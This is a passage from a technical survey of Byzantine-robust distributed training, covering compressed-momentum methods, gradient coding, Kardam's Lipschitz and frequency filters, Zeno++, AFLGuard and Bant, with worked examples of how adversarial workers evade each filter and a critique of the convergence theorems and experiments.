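Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering*, removed the need for full gradients by having workers compress changes in their momentum. After updating its momentum mᵢ with the latest batch gradient, worker i sends

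cᵢ = C(mᵢ_new − vᵢ)

and again both sides add cᵢ to vᵢ. The method, Byz-EF21-SGDM, works with batches of any size.

In RoSDHB, the server had to compute the momentum after compression, since otherwise nothing would average out the compression noise. Here the worker can compute the momentum before compressing because later messages correct whatever an earlier message left out. If β is close to 1, the momentum also changes little from one round to the next, so the server's estimate can stay close to it even when each message carries few coordinates.

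The squared gradient norm approaches a floor of 18κζ² at a rate of 1/√T. The slowest-shrinking terms do not contain α, so compression hardly increases the number of rounds in a long enough run with noisy gradients.

Liu and colleagues present their floor as smaller than that of Byz-EF21, since κ is smaller than √κ when attackers are few. With the constants included, their floor is smaller only if κ is below 1/49, which requires fewer than about 2% Byzantine workers even with the best possible aggregation rule. In the running example, their floor is 0.54, compared with 0.22 for Byz-EF21.

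The experiments used a sample of the FEMNIST handwritten characters and 20 workers, nine of them Byzantine. Workers sent a tenth of the coordinates. With nearest neighbour mixing and the geometric median, accuracy was 80.4% without an attack, 77.5% to 78.0% under sign flipping, label flipping and Fall of Empires, and 70.8% under A Little Is Enough. The theorem is far too loose to explain these results. With this many attackers, κ is at least 4.5, so the proved floor is at least 81ζ².

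### Double momentum

Byz-DM21, from *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, applies the running average twice. After updating mᵢ, the worker computes

wᵢ_new = β · wᵢ_old + (1 − β) · mᵢ_new

and sends C(wᵢ_new − vᵢ). With β = 0.9, this reduces the noise variance to about 1/38 of its original value, half of what ordinary momentum leaves.

Ordinary momentum with β = 0.95 would achieve nearly the same reduction, 1/39, with a similar delay. Its gradients would be 19 rounds old on average, compared with 18 for double momentum at β = 0.9. Double momentum has a clearer advantage in compression. At β = 0.9, a new gradient enters double momentum with a weight of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for ordinary momentum, so the change that the worker has to compress contains much less fresh noise.

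The theorem assumes no more than the one for Byz-EF21-SGDM and gives the same 1/√T rate, with a larger floor of 32κζ². Double momentum improves the terms that depend on compression, but these become negligible first in a long run. It worsens the slowest-decaying sampling-noise term. Ignoring constants, κσ² in the bound on the number of rounds becomes (κ + 1)^(3/2)σ².

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine. Both methods used β = 0.9 and sent a tenth of the coordinates, and the server applied nearest neighbour mixing and the geometric median. The table gives the highest test accuracy reached during training:

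| Attack | Single momentum, equal data | Double momentum, equal data | Single momentum, unequal data | Double momentum, unequal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 80.1% | 72.6% | 75.8% |
| A Little Is Enough | 64.1% | 63.5% | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| Fall of Empires | 64.9% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 55.6% |
| Label flipping | 72.8% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 57.1% |
| Sign flipping | 80.1% | 78.4% | 65.3% | 68.1% |

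With equal data, double momentum did slightly worse than single momentum in most cases and clearly worse under label flipping. With unequal data, it prevented a collapse under the two attacks designed to send messages close to honest ones. But both methods used the same β, so double momentum averaged over about twice as many rounds. A run of single momentum with β = 0.95 would show whether the longer average alone explains the gain.

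Top-k was not essential to withstanding those two attacks, since BR-DIANA, which uses random masks, reached about 60% under both on the same unequal data. However, BR-DIANA fell to 48% under label and sign flipping.

The variant Byz-VR-DM21 adds variance reduction, as in Byz-VR-MARINA, to update the old momentum for the new model. This doubles the gradient computation but improves the proved convergence rate to 1/T^(2/3). On unequal data, it reached 59.4% accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack and 61.4% under Fall of Empires.

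### Does sparse communication expose attackers?

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* also argues that compression helps the server identify Byzantine workers that send dense, inconsistent vectors, and Liu and colleagues make a similar argument. The server can reject any message with more than k coordinates, but a competent attacker would keep to that limit.

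Suppose an attacker wants the server's estimate of its gradient to be (−5, −3, −2), the opposite of the honest gradient. It can send the correctly formatted messages (−5, 0, 0), (0, −3, 0) and (0, 0, −2). In general, if the estimate starts at zero, an attacker can build any false vector in about α rounds and then change k coordinates of it per round. The server cannot check whether the coordinates sent were the largest of a real gradient difference, because it never sees the full difference.

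In experiments by Liu and colleagues, attackers applied Top-k before sending their messages in both the A Little Is Enough and Fall of Empires attacks, and A Little Is Enough still reduced accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Neither Byz-EF21-SGDM nor Byz-DM21 checks for dense messages, and their proofs do not need such a check because the (f, κ) inequality holds for any Byzantine vectors.

Ghosh and colleagues' analysis of their length filter without error feedback gives a rough measure of how much enforcing the format helps. At α = 10, their proof holds with up to about 1.7% Byzantine workers if those workers must compress their false gradients correctly, and up to about 1.3% if they can send anything. Part of this small difference arises because the server filters by the lengths of the uncompressed gradients in the restricted case. Correct compression is a reasonable assumption when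 separate hardware, such as a network switch that serves a whole rack of machines, does the compressing.

### Overlapping data instead of stored history

Methods based on EF21 rely on the server's estimate for each worker, which is useful only if the worker keeps its identity and stays honest. Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, use gradient coding instead. As in Sohn and colleagues' codes for sign voting, workers process overlapping shares of the data, which makes honest messages more alike. In each round, the server randomly reassigns the n parts of the data, and every worker computes the gradients on r of them and sends the average.

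If ζ² measures how much the gradients on different parts vary, an honest message has an expected squared distance from the overall average of at most

((n − r)/(r(n − 1))) · ζ²

With 100 workers, this is about a third of ζ² for r = 3 and 4% for r = 20. At r = 100, every honest worker computes the same gradient, so the error floor disappears. However, each worker must do r times as much gradient computation per round and needs a copy of the whole dataset.

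Li and colleagues tested the uncompressed method on a linear regression with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine. With r = 20, it performed nearly as well as DRACO, an earlier coding method that removes the attackers' influence completely but requires 41 gradients per worker.

The compressed version uses separate random masks instead of Top-k and has no error feedback, so compression noise leaves an error floor even at r = 100. In a test with 30 Byzantine workers among 100, each worker computed three gradients and sent 30 of 100 coordinates. With nearest neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean, coding gave a lower training loss than both the same rule without coding and Ghosh and colleagues' length filter. Without mixing, the length filter did slightly better than coding. The attackers only reversed and doubled their own messages, so the test does not cover attacks that imitate honest gradients.

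## Kardam: filtering stale gradients by how fast they change

Almost every defence described so far compares messages that workers computed on the same version of the model. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta point out in *Zeno++* (2019) that an asynchronous server receives gradients one at a time, so it has nothing to compare them with.

Collecting the last ten gradients and taking their median does not solve the problem, because all ten may come from one fast Byzantine worker. Even gradients from ten honest workers differ if the model moved in between. On the loss x²/2, the gradient equals x, so workers that compute it at 1, 0.9 and 0.8 send different gradients even with no noise and identical data. How much honest gradients should differ depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. A full description of the curvature takes d² numbers for a model with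 d parameters, far too many for a large model.

Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, instead estimate the rate of change with a single number per worker. Their method, Kardam, was the first designed to protect asynchronous training against Byzantine workers. Kardam passes each gradient through two filters and then gives it less weight the staler it is.

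### The Lipschitz filter

On an L-smooth loss, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. The server does not know L, which is also called the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, but it can observe how fast gradients actually change. Each worker i compares its latest gradient with its previous one and computes its empirical Lipschitz coefficient

L̂ᵢ = ‖gᵢ − gᵢ,prev‖ / ‖θᵢ − θᵢ,prev‖

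where θᵢ and θᵢ,prev are the versions of the model that the worker used. When gᵢ arrives, the server computes a similar ratio, comparing it with g_last, the gradient behind the latest update:

‖gᵢ − g_last‖ / ‖θ_t − θ_{t−1}‖

The denominator is the length of that update. The gradient passes if this ratio is no larger than the (n − f)/n quantile of the workers' coefficients. With ten workers and f = 3, this threshold is the seventh smallest of the ten coefficients.

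With the loss x²/2 and a step size of 0.1, the server has just used the gradient 1 to move the model from 1 to 0.9. Every honest coefficient is 1, because the gradient changes as fast as the model. A fresh honest gradient is 0.9, which differs from the last one by 0.1 after a move of 0.1, so its coefficient is 1 and it passes. A Byzantine worker that multiplies its gradient by −10 sends −9, which differs from the last gradient by 10 after the same move. Its coefficient is 100, so the server rejects it.

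Byzantine workers can lie about their coefficients, but they cannot push the threshold outside the range of the honest ones. The seventh smallest coefficient is the largest of the seven honest ones if all three Byzantine workers report huge numbers, and the fourth smallest honest one if all three report zero.

The filter also rejects some honest gradients. Damaskinos and colleagues expect it to reject gradients from fast workers that reach a strongly curved region before the others, and from slow workers whose models are still in such a region after the others have left it. Staleness alone can also cause a rejection. In the example, the server rejects a slow worker's gradient of 1.2, computed at x = 1.2, because it gives a ratio of 2.

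### Why the server must limit each worker

The Lipschitz filter cannot prevent flooding, in which Byzantine workers report far more often than honest ones. Damaskinos and colleagues proved that when delays are unbounded, a method cannot tolerate even one Byzantine worker unless it limits how many gradients in a row it accepts from each worker.

In the proof, a Byzantine worker is faster than all the honest ones, whose messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. The server may then receive only false gradients for as long as the attacker likes. If it keeps accepting them, the attacker can steer the model in any direction. Damaskinos and colleagues also sketch a second proof, in which a method without such a limit could be used to reach agreement among computers in an asynchronous network where some are faulty. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that such agreement is impossible.

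The first argument assumes that the server cannot recognise a bad gradient by itself, though it might if it had trusted data. Without such data, the server has to limit how often it accepts gradients from the same source. Limiting each worker separately would not be enough, because colluding workers could take turns.

Kardam's frequency filter therefore limits how many recent gradients any group of f workers can supply. The server keeps a list of the workers that sent the last 2f accepted gradients. When a new gradient passes the Lipschitz filter, the server adds its sender to the list, which then has 2f + 1 entries. It rejects the gradient if any f workers together account for more than f of these entries. With f = 3, the three Byzantine workers can supply at most three of any seven consecutive accepted gradients, so at least four come from honest workers.

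This rule in effect requires all seven entries to come from different workers. If one worker appeared twice, it and two others on the list would account for at least four entries, which is over the limit. After each accepted gradient, a worker therefore has to wait until the server has accepted gradients from six others.

Training then loses much of the benefit of asynchrony. Suppose nine workers report once a minute and a tenth reports ten times a minute. The fast worker can supply at most one in seven accepted gradients, or about 1.5 per minute, so the server discards at least 8.5 of its ten. If the three Byzantine workers in a group of ten send nothing, the seven honest ones have to take turns in a fixed order, at the pace of the slowest. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may be too harsh and can lead to a randomly shuffled round-robin schedule, but they leave open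 how serious this problem is.

The frequency filter also requires the server to know who sent each gradient. Xie and colleagues object that Byzantine workers may fake their identities. A synchronous server can discard messages that carry the same identity twice in a round, but an asynchronous server expects some workers to report more often than others.

### Down-weighting stale gradients

A gradient that passes both filters may still be badly out of date. The server therefore multiplies it by a weight Λ(τ), where τ is its staleness:

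θ_new = θ_old − γ · Λ(τ) · g

The weight is 1 for a fresh gradient and falls as τ grows. Damaskinos and colleagues compared three such functions. DynSGD, an earlier method for honest workers, uses 1/(1 + τ), and the other two are exponential:

| Staleness τ | 1/(1 + τ) | e^(−0.2τ) | e^(−0.5τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.000006 |

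The weights reduce the harm from delayed gradients but do little against attackers. Each worker reports which version of the model it used, so a Byzantine worker can claim to have used the latest version and receive full weight unless the server checks the claim.

Under the step size in the convergence theorem, the weights matter only when several gradients enter the same update. The theorem allows the server to wait for M gradients before each update, and it divides the step size by their average weight. In fully asynchronous training M is 1, so the division cancels the weight exactly, and a stale gradient moves the model as far as a fresh one of the same length.

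### How many gradients are useful

Because the threshold is a quantile, the filter is expected to discard some honest gradients even without an attack. Damaskinos and colleagues give bounds on the useful share:

(n − 2f)/(n − f) ≤ useful share ≤ (n − f)/n

For n = 10 and f = 3, this is between 4/7 and 7/10. The upper bound describes training without attackers, where seven of the ten workers have coefficients at or below the threshold and the other three are above it.

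The lower bound corresponds to an attack in which the three Byzantine workers keep their coefficients tiny. This lowers the threshold to the fourth smallest honest coefficient, so four honest workers and the three attackers pass. Four sevenths of the gradients that pass are therefore honest. If all ten workers report equally often, only 40% of the gradients that reach the server are both honest and accepted.

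Neither bound includes the losses from the frequency filter, which grow when workers differ in speed.

### False gradients that change slowly

The Lipschitz filter measures how much a gradient has changed, not where it points. A Byzantine worker that repeats the last accepted gradient has a Lipschitz ratio of zero and always passes, even if that direction no longer lowers the loss. Damaskinos and colleagues describe a similar attack as the most effective way to slow training, in which attackers send gradients with coefficients so small that they hardly move the model.

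Together, the two filters limit how far false gradients can drift. They accept at most f false gradients in a row, and each can differ from the gradient before it by at most the threshold times the length of the latest update. With a step size of 0.1/L and a threshold near L, that difference is about a tenth of the gradient's length, so three false gradients can drift by about a third of that length. The drift shrinks with the step size, which is the main idea behind the proof of robustness.

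With the loss x²/2, even a small drift can stop training. The last accepted gradient was 1 and the model is at 0.9. Three Byzantine workers send 1.1, 1.21 and 1.331. Each has a ratio of 1, so all three pass, and the model moves to 0.54. A fresh honest gradient is then 0.54, which differs from the last accepted one, 1.331, by 0.8 after a move of 0.13. Its ratio is 6, so the server rejects it and will reject every other honest gradient computed on this model. The frequency filter meanwhile blocks the three attackers. Once no older gradients are on their way, the model stays at 0.54 permanently, although all three false gradients pointed towards the minimum.

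This example has no noise, so real cases are less clear-cut. The supplement to *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* argues that training always continues, but the argument is based only on the number of honest workers that the frequency filter leaves available, not on whether their gradients pass the Lipschitz filter.

Noise causes a different problem, because the server's ratio and the workers' coefficients cover different stretches of training. Noise makes two honest gradients differ even if the model has barely moved. The server divides this difference by the length of one update, while a worker divides it by the distance the model has moved since its previous gradient. If ten workers take turns, that distance can be ten updates long, so the ratio for an honest gradient can be ten times a typical honest coefficient, far above the threshold.

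Differences between workers' data would have a similar effect, because the gap between two workers' gradients would not shrink with the step size. Kardam's theorems exclude this case by assuming that all honest workers draw on the same data.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) found a related weakness when it adapted the filter for LiuBei, a method in which workers check the models they receive from servers that may be Byzantine. A Byzantine server can construct a model that passes the filter but is arbitrarily far from the correct models. LiuBei therefore adds a second filter, which limits the distance between successive models.

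### What the theorems guarantee

Damaskinos and colleagues define a method as Byzantine-resilient if the gradient converges to zero with probability one. Their main robustness theorem gives less than that. It shows that, after an initial period, the accepted gradients point on average within an angle a of the true gradient, where

sin a ≈ σ / ‖∇L_H‖

If the true gradient is twice as long as the typical noise σ, the angle is at most 30 degrees. The theorem gives no guarantee when the gradient's length is σ or less. With a fixed batch size, this can happen because the gradient shrinks while the noise remains, as in sign voting, although the supplement argues that any meaningful gradient is longer than its noise. Larger batches postpone the problem.

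The theorem also requires n > 3f + 1. The paper's main experiments use ten workers with f = 3, which is one worker too few.

A separate theorem bounds the average squared gradient norm over T updates. Some of its terms shrink as T grows, but three remain:

d·s² + 2LRs√d + L²R²

Here s is the noise in a single coordinate and R is the radius of the region that contains the model. For a fixed s, having a hundred times as many parameters multiplies the first term by 100 and the second by 10. Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, criticise Kardam and other early asynchronous defences for this dependence on dimension. They also note that the guaranteed error does not vanish with more data, even if no worker is Byzantine.

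The dependence on dimension is partly a matter of notation. Since d·s² is the total noise σ², the three terms add up to (σ + LR)², and the σ² in other methods' bounds is also a sum over all coordinates. The L²R² term is a more serious weakness. The proof uses LR as a bound on the gradient norm, so the error floor is at least as high as the largest squared gradient norm the proof allows, and even an untrained model would satisfy the bound. The floor also doesn't fall when there are fewer attackers, because it doesn't depend on f.

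### Experiments with Kardam

Damaskinos and colleagues tested Kardam mostly without attackers. They argue that nobody can test every possible attack, so resilience has to be proved mathematically and experiments should measure its overhead. Because the convergence bound also guarantees little, the case for Kardam's robustness is weak.

The researchers trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with ten workers and f = 3. The simulated staleness averaged 12 updates with a standard deviation of 4. Asynchronous training without down-weighting diverged. Training converged faster with the weight e^(−0.2τ) than with 1/(1 + τ), but e^(−0.5τ) slowed training because it reduced many of the gradients to almost nothing. When the researchers made the staleness much larger, 1/(1 + τ) did better than e^(−0.2τ), whose weights had become tiny. The results on EMNIST,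 a set of handwritten characters, were similar.

Without an attack, Kardam dropped 19.6% of the gradients with e^(−0.2τ) and 27.9% with 1/(1 + τ). Under its theorem, at most 70% of gradients can be useful, but 80% and 72% passed here. Damaskinos and colleagues regard the results as consistent with the theorem because both drop rates are below f/n = 30%. The proof relies on the filter always cutting off the top three workers out of ten, which need not happen because the ratio the filter tests is not one of the coefficients that set the threshold. The low drop rates also suggest that noise did not inflate the honest ratios much in this test.

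In the only attack that Damaskinos and colleagues reported, three of the ten workers multiplied their gradients by −10, and Kardam filtered out all of the false gradients. Such abrupt changes are the easiest for a Lipschitz filter to detect. They did not report how many honest gradients the server accepted during the attack, or how accurate the model became. A server that rejected every gradient would have achieved the same result. Xie and colleagues later found that Kardam rejected nearly 99% of the honest gradients under this attack.

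Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, repeated the attack with 30 workers, three of them Byzantine, on CIFAR-10. They varied f, the number of Byzantine workers that Kardam was set to tolerate, and counted how many gradients each filter removed:

| f assumed by Kardam | Honest, removed by frequency filter | Honest, removed by Lipschitz filter | Honest, total | Byzantine, total |
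|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.2% | 41.0% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 56.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 | 85.1% | 3.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

Kardam removed honest and false gradients at nearly identical rates, so it did no better than discarding gradients at random. Training did not converge at any of these settings. The frequency filter accounts for most of the gradients removed in the last row. With f = 14, which is more than Kardam's guarantee allows for 30 workers, the 28 workers whose gradients were accepted most recently have to wait, so only two are eligible at any time. If workers reported in random order, the filter would reject 93% of the gradients that reached it.

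The gap between 51% and the original 100% for false gradients is harder to explain. Yang and Li used three times as many workers and batches a quarter of the size, so their gradients were noisier. It may also matter that the server compares each gradient with the last one it accepted, so once a false gradient gets through, the next honest one looks like an abrupt change.

Results without attackers also vary. Yang and Li found that Kardam converged about as fast per pass through the data as plain asynchronous training, with slightly lower accuracy, but took about 30% more time. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) adapted the original Kardam code for handwritten digits. With 20 workers and f = 5, Kardam reached only 70.3% accuracy at the best of three step sizes, while every other method reached at least 98.7%. The simulated workers reported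 at very different rates, and each had to wait for ten others after an accepted gradient, so the frequency filter probably discarded much of what the fastest workers sent.

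## Zeno++: testing each gradient against trusted data

Kardam does not check a gradient's direction. To do that, the server needs a reliable reference. In Zeno++, Xie and colleagues give it a small, trusted dataset that the workers cannot alter. The server estimates how an update with each incoming gradient would change the loss on this dataset and discards the gradient if the estimated change is not good enough.

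Zeno++ is based on Zeno, a synchronous method from 2018 by Xie and colleagues in which the server ranks potentially faulty workers. Zeno needs only one honest worker, not a majority. Ranking is impossible when gradients arrive one at a time, so Zeno++ uses a fixed threshold instead.

### The descent score

Let ℓ be the loss on a random batch of trusted data, called the trial loss here. The descent score of a gradient g is

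ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ − γg) − ρ‖g‖²

The first two terms measure how much a step along g lowers the trial loss, and the last penalizes long steps. Some open training runs for language models now score workers by a similar drop in loss.

Calculating this score exactly would mean running the model on trial data for every incoming gradient, which Xie and colleagues consider too slow. For a short step, the drop in trial loss is close to γ⟨v, g⟩, where v is the gradient of the trial loss and ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The server can compute v once and use it to test many gradients. Zeno++ then works as follows:

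1. The server receives a gradient from any worker and rescales it to the length of v. The result is g.
2. It accepts g if γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε, where ε is a small tolerance. Otherwise it discards g and waits for the next message.
3. After accepting g, it updates the model to θ − γg.
4. In the background, it recomputes v from time to time on a fresh trial batch and the current model. In the main experiments v was at most ten updates old.

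This test uses only the gradient and v. The server keeps no record of individual workers, so a Byzantine worker gains nothing by faking its identity, and the set of Byzantine workers can change between updates. Honest workers do not need to be in the majority, because the server never compares workers with one another. Although v must be reasonably fresh, the server does not need to know how stale a worker's gradient is, because an old gradient passes if it still points in a useful direction.

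### The test as an angle

After rescaling, g and v have the same length, so ⟨v, g⟩ = ‖v‖² cos φ, where φ is the angle between them. Dividing the acceptance condition by γ‖v‖² gives

cos φ ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

The main experiments used γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1, which makes the right-hand side 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖². How strict the test is therefore depends on the length of v:

| ‖v‖² | Smallest cosine accepted | Largest angle accepted | Length of the step |
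|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 89.4° | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0 | 90° | 0.22 |
| 1 | −0.08 | 94.6° | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | −0.48 | 119° | 0.045 |
| 0.098 or less | −1 | 180° | 0.031 or less |

When ‖v‖² is 1, a gradient can point slightly against v and still pass. Once ‖v‖² falls below about 0.098, a gradient in any direction passes, even one opposite to v.

Near a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, the test may therefore stop filtering. The steps there are also short, and each can raise the trial loss by only about 0.01. But many short steps add up if attackers send most of them, and they can push the model outwards until v is long enough for the server to start rejecting them again. In practice, v comes from a small batch, so noise may keep it long even at a stationary point. The server then keeps filtering, but it compares gradients with noise.

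The first-order approximation leaves another gap because it ignores the curvature of the loss. Take the loss ‖θ‖²/2 with at least two parameters and no noise, so that v = θ, and suppose the model is far from the minimum at zero. A Byzantine worker sends gradients at the largest accepted angle, with a cosine of about 0.02. According to the approximation, each step lowers the loss slightly. In fact the step goes almost sideways and ends further from the minimum, because the squared distance is multiplied by

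1 − 2γ cos φ + γ² = 1 − 0.004 + 0.01 = 1.006

If the model received only such gradients, it would move away without limit, even though each one passes the test. The exact descent score would reject them. On an L-smooth loss, the penalty offsets the curvature if ρ is at least Lγ²/2. With the values used in the experiments, this requires L to be at most 0.4.

Honest gradients can offset this attack. In the example, an honest gradient multiplies the squared distance by 0.81, which undoes about 35 false gradients. When ‖v‖² is 1 and the test is more lenient, it undoes about eight. If all workers report equally often, the model still reaches the minimum with four Byzantine workers out of ten, but with eight it stalls where the squared gradient is about 0.4.

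### What the convergence theorem guarantees

For non-convex losses, Xie and colleagues assume that ‖v‖² always lies between two positive numbers, V₂ and V₁. They also assume that the true squared gradient never exceeds V₁, and that the mean squared distance between the trial gradient and the true one is at most V₃. Let τ be the largest staleness of v. If

ρ ≥ α√γ · V₁/V₂

the theorem bounds the average squared gradient over T accepted updates by

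Δ/(α√γT) + (√γ/α) · O(τ²V₁ + V₃ + ε)

In this theorem, α is a constant that sets the convergence rate, not the compression ratio. Xie and colleagues conclude that with a step size of γ = 1/(LT), the bound shrinks as 1/(α√T), regardless of the number of Byzantine workers.

This conclusion treats α as fixed, which conflicts with the acceptance test. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a gradient can pass only if

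ρ ≤ γ(1 + ε/V₂)

As γ gets smaller, the ρ that the theorem requires shrinks in proportion to √γ, but the largest ρ at which the server can still accept some gradients shrinks in proportion to γ. With V₁ = V₂ = L = 1, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the server would reject every gradient, honest or false, if T were larger than 121.

The paper does not combine the two conditions. Together they imply that

α ≤ √γ · (V₂ + ε)/V₁

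so α has to shrink along with the step size. Putting the largest allowed α into the theorem gives

(V₁/(V₂ + ε)) · [ Δ/(γT) + O(τ²V₁ + V₃ + ε) ]

With γ = 1/(LT), the first term in the brackets is LΔ, which does not shrink as T grows. With a fixed step size, it shrinks like 1/T, but no choice of step size reduces the second term. The theorem therefore shows at best that the gradient falls to an error floor, not that it goes to zero.

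That floor is too high to be informative. The theorem already assumes that the squared gradient is at most V₁, and the floor is at least half of V₁ because one of the terms in the proof is V₁/2. For the γ and ρ in the main experiments, the floor is at least 25 times V₁. The theorem also counts only accepted updates, so it does not bound how long they take to arrive or guarantee that any of them come from honest workers.

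Molodtsov and colleagues found a separate error in the convergence proof of the original Zeno. The proof treats each trial batch as independent of the updated model, although the server used that batch to choose the update. The proof for Zeno++ instead uses V₃ to bound the distance between the trial data's gradient and the true gradient.

### Experiments with Zeno++

With so weak a guarantee, the case for Zeno++ depends mainly on its experiments. Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten workers. The server kept 2,500 of the 50,000 training images as trusted data, and the workers shared the rest at random. Four or eight workers multiplied their gradients by −10. The researchers simulated asynchrony by drawing each worker's delay at random up to a maximum, and recorded how many honest gradients each method rejected:

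| Byzantine workers | Maximum delay | Rejected by Zeno++ | Rejected by Kardam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 47.4% | 80.6% |
| 0 | 10 | 49.4% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 47.9% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 15 | 56.7% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 5 | 52.7% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 15 | 60.5% | 99.8% |

With four attackers, Zeno++ converged slightly more slowly than plain asynchronous training did without an attack. With eight, it was slower but still made reasonable progress, while plain training and Kardam failed.

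Xie and colleagues attribute Kardam's failure partly to a violated assumption. Kardam's guarantee requires that at least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 successive gradients come from honest workers, but attackers in these tests could send long runs of false gradients. Kardam also rejected more than 80% of honest gradients when there were no attackers, so the violated assumption cannot be the whole explanation. Noise and staleness probably contributed, because they can inflate the ratios that Kardam tests.

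Zeno++ also wastes about half of the honest workers' computation. Batch noise is a likely reason. Because v and a worker's gradient each contain their own noise, the cosine between them is typically about ‖∇L_H‖²/(‖∇L_H‖² + σ²), even if the worker's gradient is fresh. When the noise σ² is 49 times the squared length of the true gradient, the cosine is typically about 0.02, which is the threshold for a long v, so about half of the honest gradients would fail.

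The reported rates cover only honest gradients, but we can also use them to infer how the test treats flipped ones. Rescaling removes the factor of 10, so a flipped gradient has the opposite cosine from the honest gradient it replaces. Whenever ‖v‖² is below 5, the threshold is negative, and flipped gradients pass at least as often as honest ones fail. Xie and colleagues write that Zeno++ can filter out most harmful gradients. If it did so while rejecting half of the honest ones, ‖v‖² must have been above 5 for much of the training, when the test is strictest.

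They also trained a model on the server's 2,500 images alone, to test whether the workers were contributing anything. This model did badly even with a tuned step size. Zeno++ did much better under attack, so the honest gradients that passed were useful. Kardam did worse than the server-only model. Zeno++ gave the server little extra work. The server computed gradients on 128 trial images every ten updates, which is about 13 images per update, or a tenth of a worker's batch.

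In a second test, on a language model trained on Wikipedia text, Zeno++ rejected 10.1% of honest gradients and Kardam rejected 99.9%, whether there were zero, four or six attackers. This test used different settings, ρ/γ = 0.5 and ε = 2. With these, the server required an angle below about 60° when v was long, but accepted every direction once ‖v‖² fell below 1.33. The low rejection rate could mean that honest gradients agreed well with v or that v was short.

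The attacks in these experiments were flipped gradients and, in additional CIFAR-10 tests, flipped labels. Neither was designed to exploit the range of angles that Zeno++ accepts.

### AFLGuard: testing distance instead of angle

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, keep the trusted data but drop the rescaling. Their server accepts a gradient if

‖g − v‖ ≤ λ‖v‖

and applies it at its original length. They describe this as a check on both direction and length. For λ below 1 it is, because every accepted gradient then lies within 90° of v. But the experiments used λ = 1.5 or 1.8. At these values, the server accepts v reversed and shortened to half or 80% of its length, since −0.5v lies at a distance of exactly 1.5‖v‖ from v.

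Suppose the loss is x²/2 and there is no noise. With λ = 1.5, each false gradient can undo half of an honest step, so training stops making progress if more than two thirds of the messages are false. With λ = 1.8, the limit is five ninths.

Yet Fang and colleagues' theorem covers any number of Byzantine workers. It assumes a strongly convex loss, identically distributed data and an up-to-date v. It also implies a limit on λ that excludes the values used in the experiments. The error in the bound shrinks over time only if λ is below 2μ/(μ + L), where μ is again the curvature of the loss, and this limit never exceeds 1. For the synthetic regression problem they use to check the theory, λ would have to be below about 0.5, but they set it to 1.5.

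AFLGuard nevertheless did well in their tests, which had 20% Byzantine workers by default. On CIFAR-10, its test error was 26% without an attack, 30% when attackers multiplied their gradients by −10, and 36% under an attack adapted to AFLGuard. Zeno++ had errors of 41%, 60% and 82% in the same three tests. On handwritten digits, AFLGuard's accuracy hardly changed even with 45% Byzantine workers, a share below the limits in the example.

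This comparison differs from the original Zeno++ experiments. Fang and colleagues used a simplified version of Zeno++ that accepts any gradient with a positive cosine and leaves out ρ and ε. The server had only 100 trusted examples, half of them from a single class. The adapted attack is designed for a server that averages the updates it accepts, but AFLGuard applies them one at a time. An attack designed for single updates might do more damage.

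Both methods also blocked most backdoors. On handwritten digits, the attackers' trigger worked on 1% of test images under either defence and on all of them with no defence. But these attackers enlarged their updates before sending them, which makes the updates easier for AFLGuard to detect. A smaller backdoor update could lie much closer to v.

### Bant: weighting workers by the trial loss

Molodtsov and colleagues' method, Bant, gives each worker a weight instead of accepting or rejecting its gradient. In each round, the server calculates how much each worker's gradient alone would lower the trial loss, counting any increase as zero, and divides each result by the total to get the worker's share. In the experiments, a worker's new weight was half its old weight plus half this share. If a worker's gradient would raise the trial loss, the server leaves it out of that round's update, however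 much weight the worker has built up.

Bant calculates the actual drop in trial loss, so it does not have the curvature problem of Zeno++. However, it has to evaluate the trial loss separately for each worker. It is also synchronous, because the server has to wait for all participating workers before it can set the weights. In a test on heart recordings, a round of Bant took about 12% longer than a round of undefended training.

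A second version, AutoBant, chooses all the weights together so that the combined step lowers the trial loss as much as possible. Its guarantee extends to non-convex losses, with an error floor of

3ζ² + 2E_N + 4δ/γ

where ζ² bounds each honest worker's squared distance from the average gradient, E_N is the error from having only N trial examples, and δ is the error in choosing the weights. E_N shrinks roughly like 1/N.

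For ζ² = 0.09, the first term is 0.27 with or without attackers. A server that uses a robust aggregation rule on full gradients has a floor of 4κζ², which is lower than 3ζ² with the best possible κ if fewer than 30% of workers are Byzantine. Trusted data matter most when at least half of the workers are attackers, because robust aggregation then fails.

### When trusted data differ from workers' data

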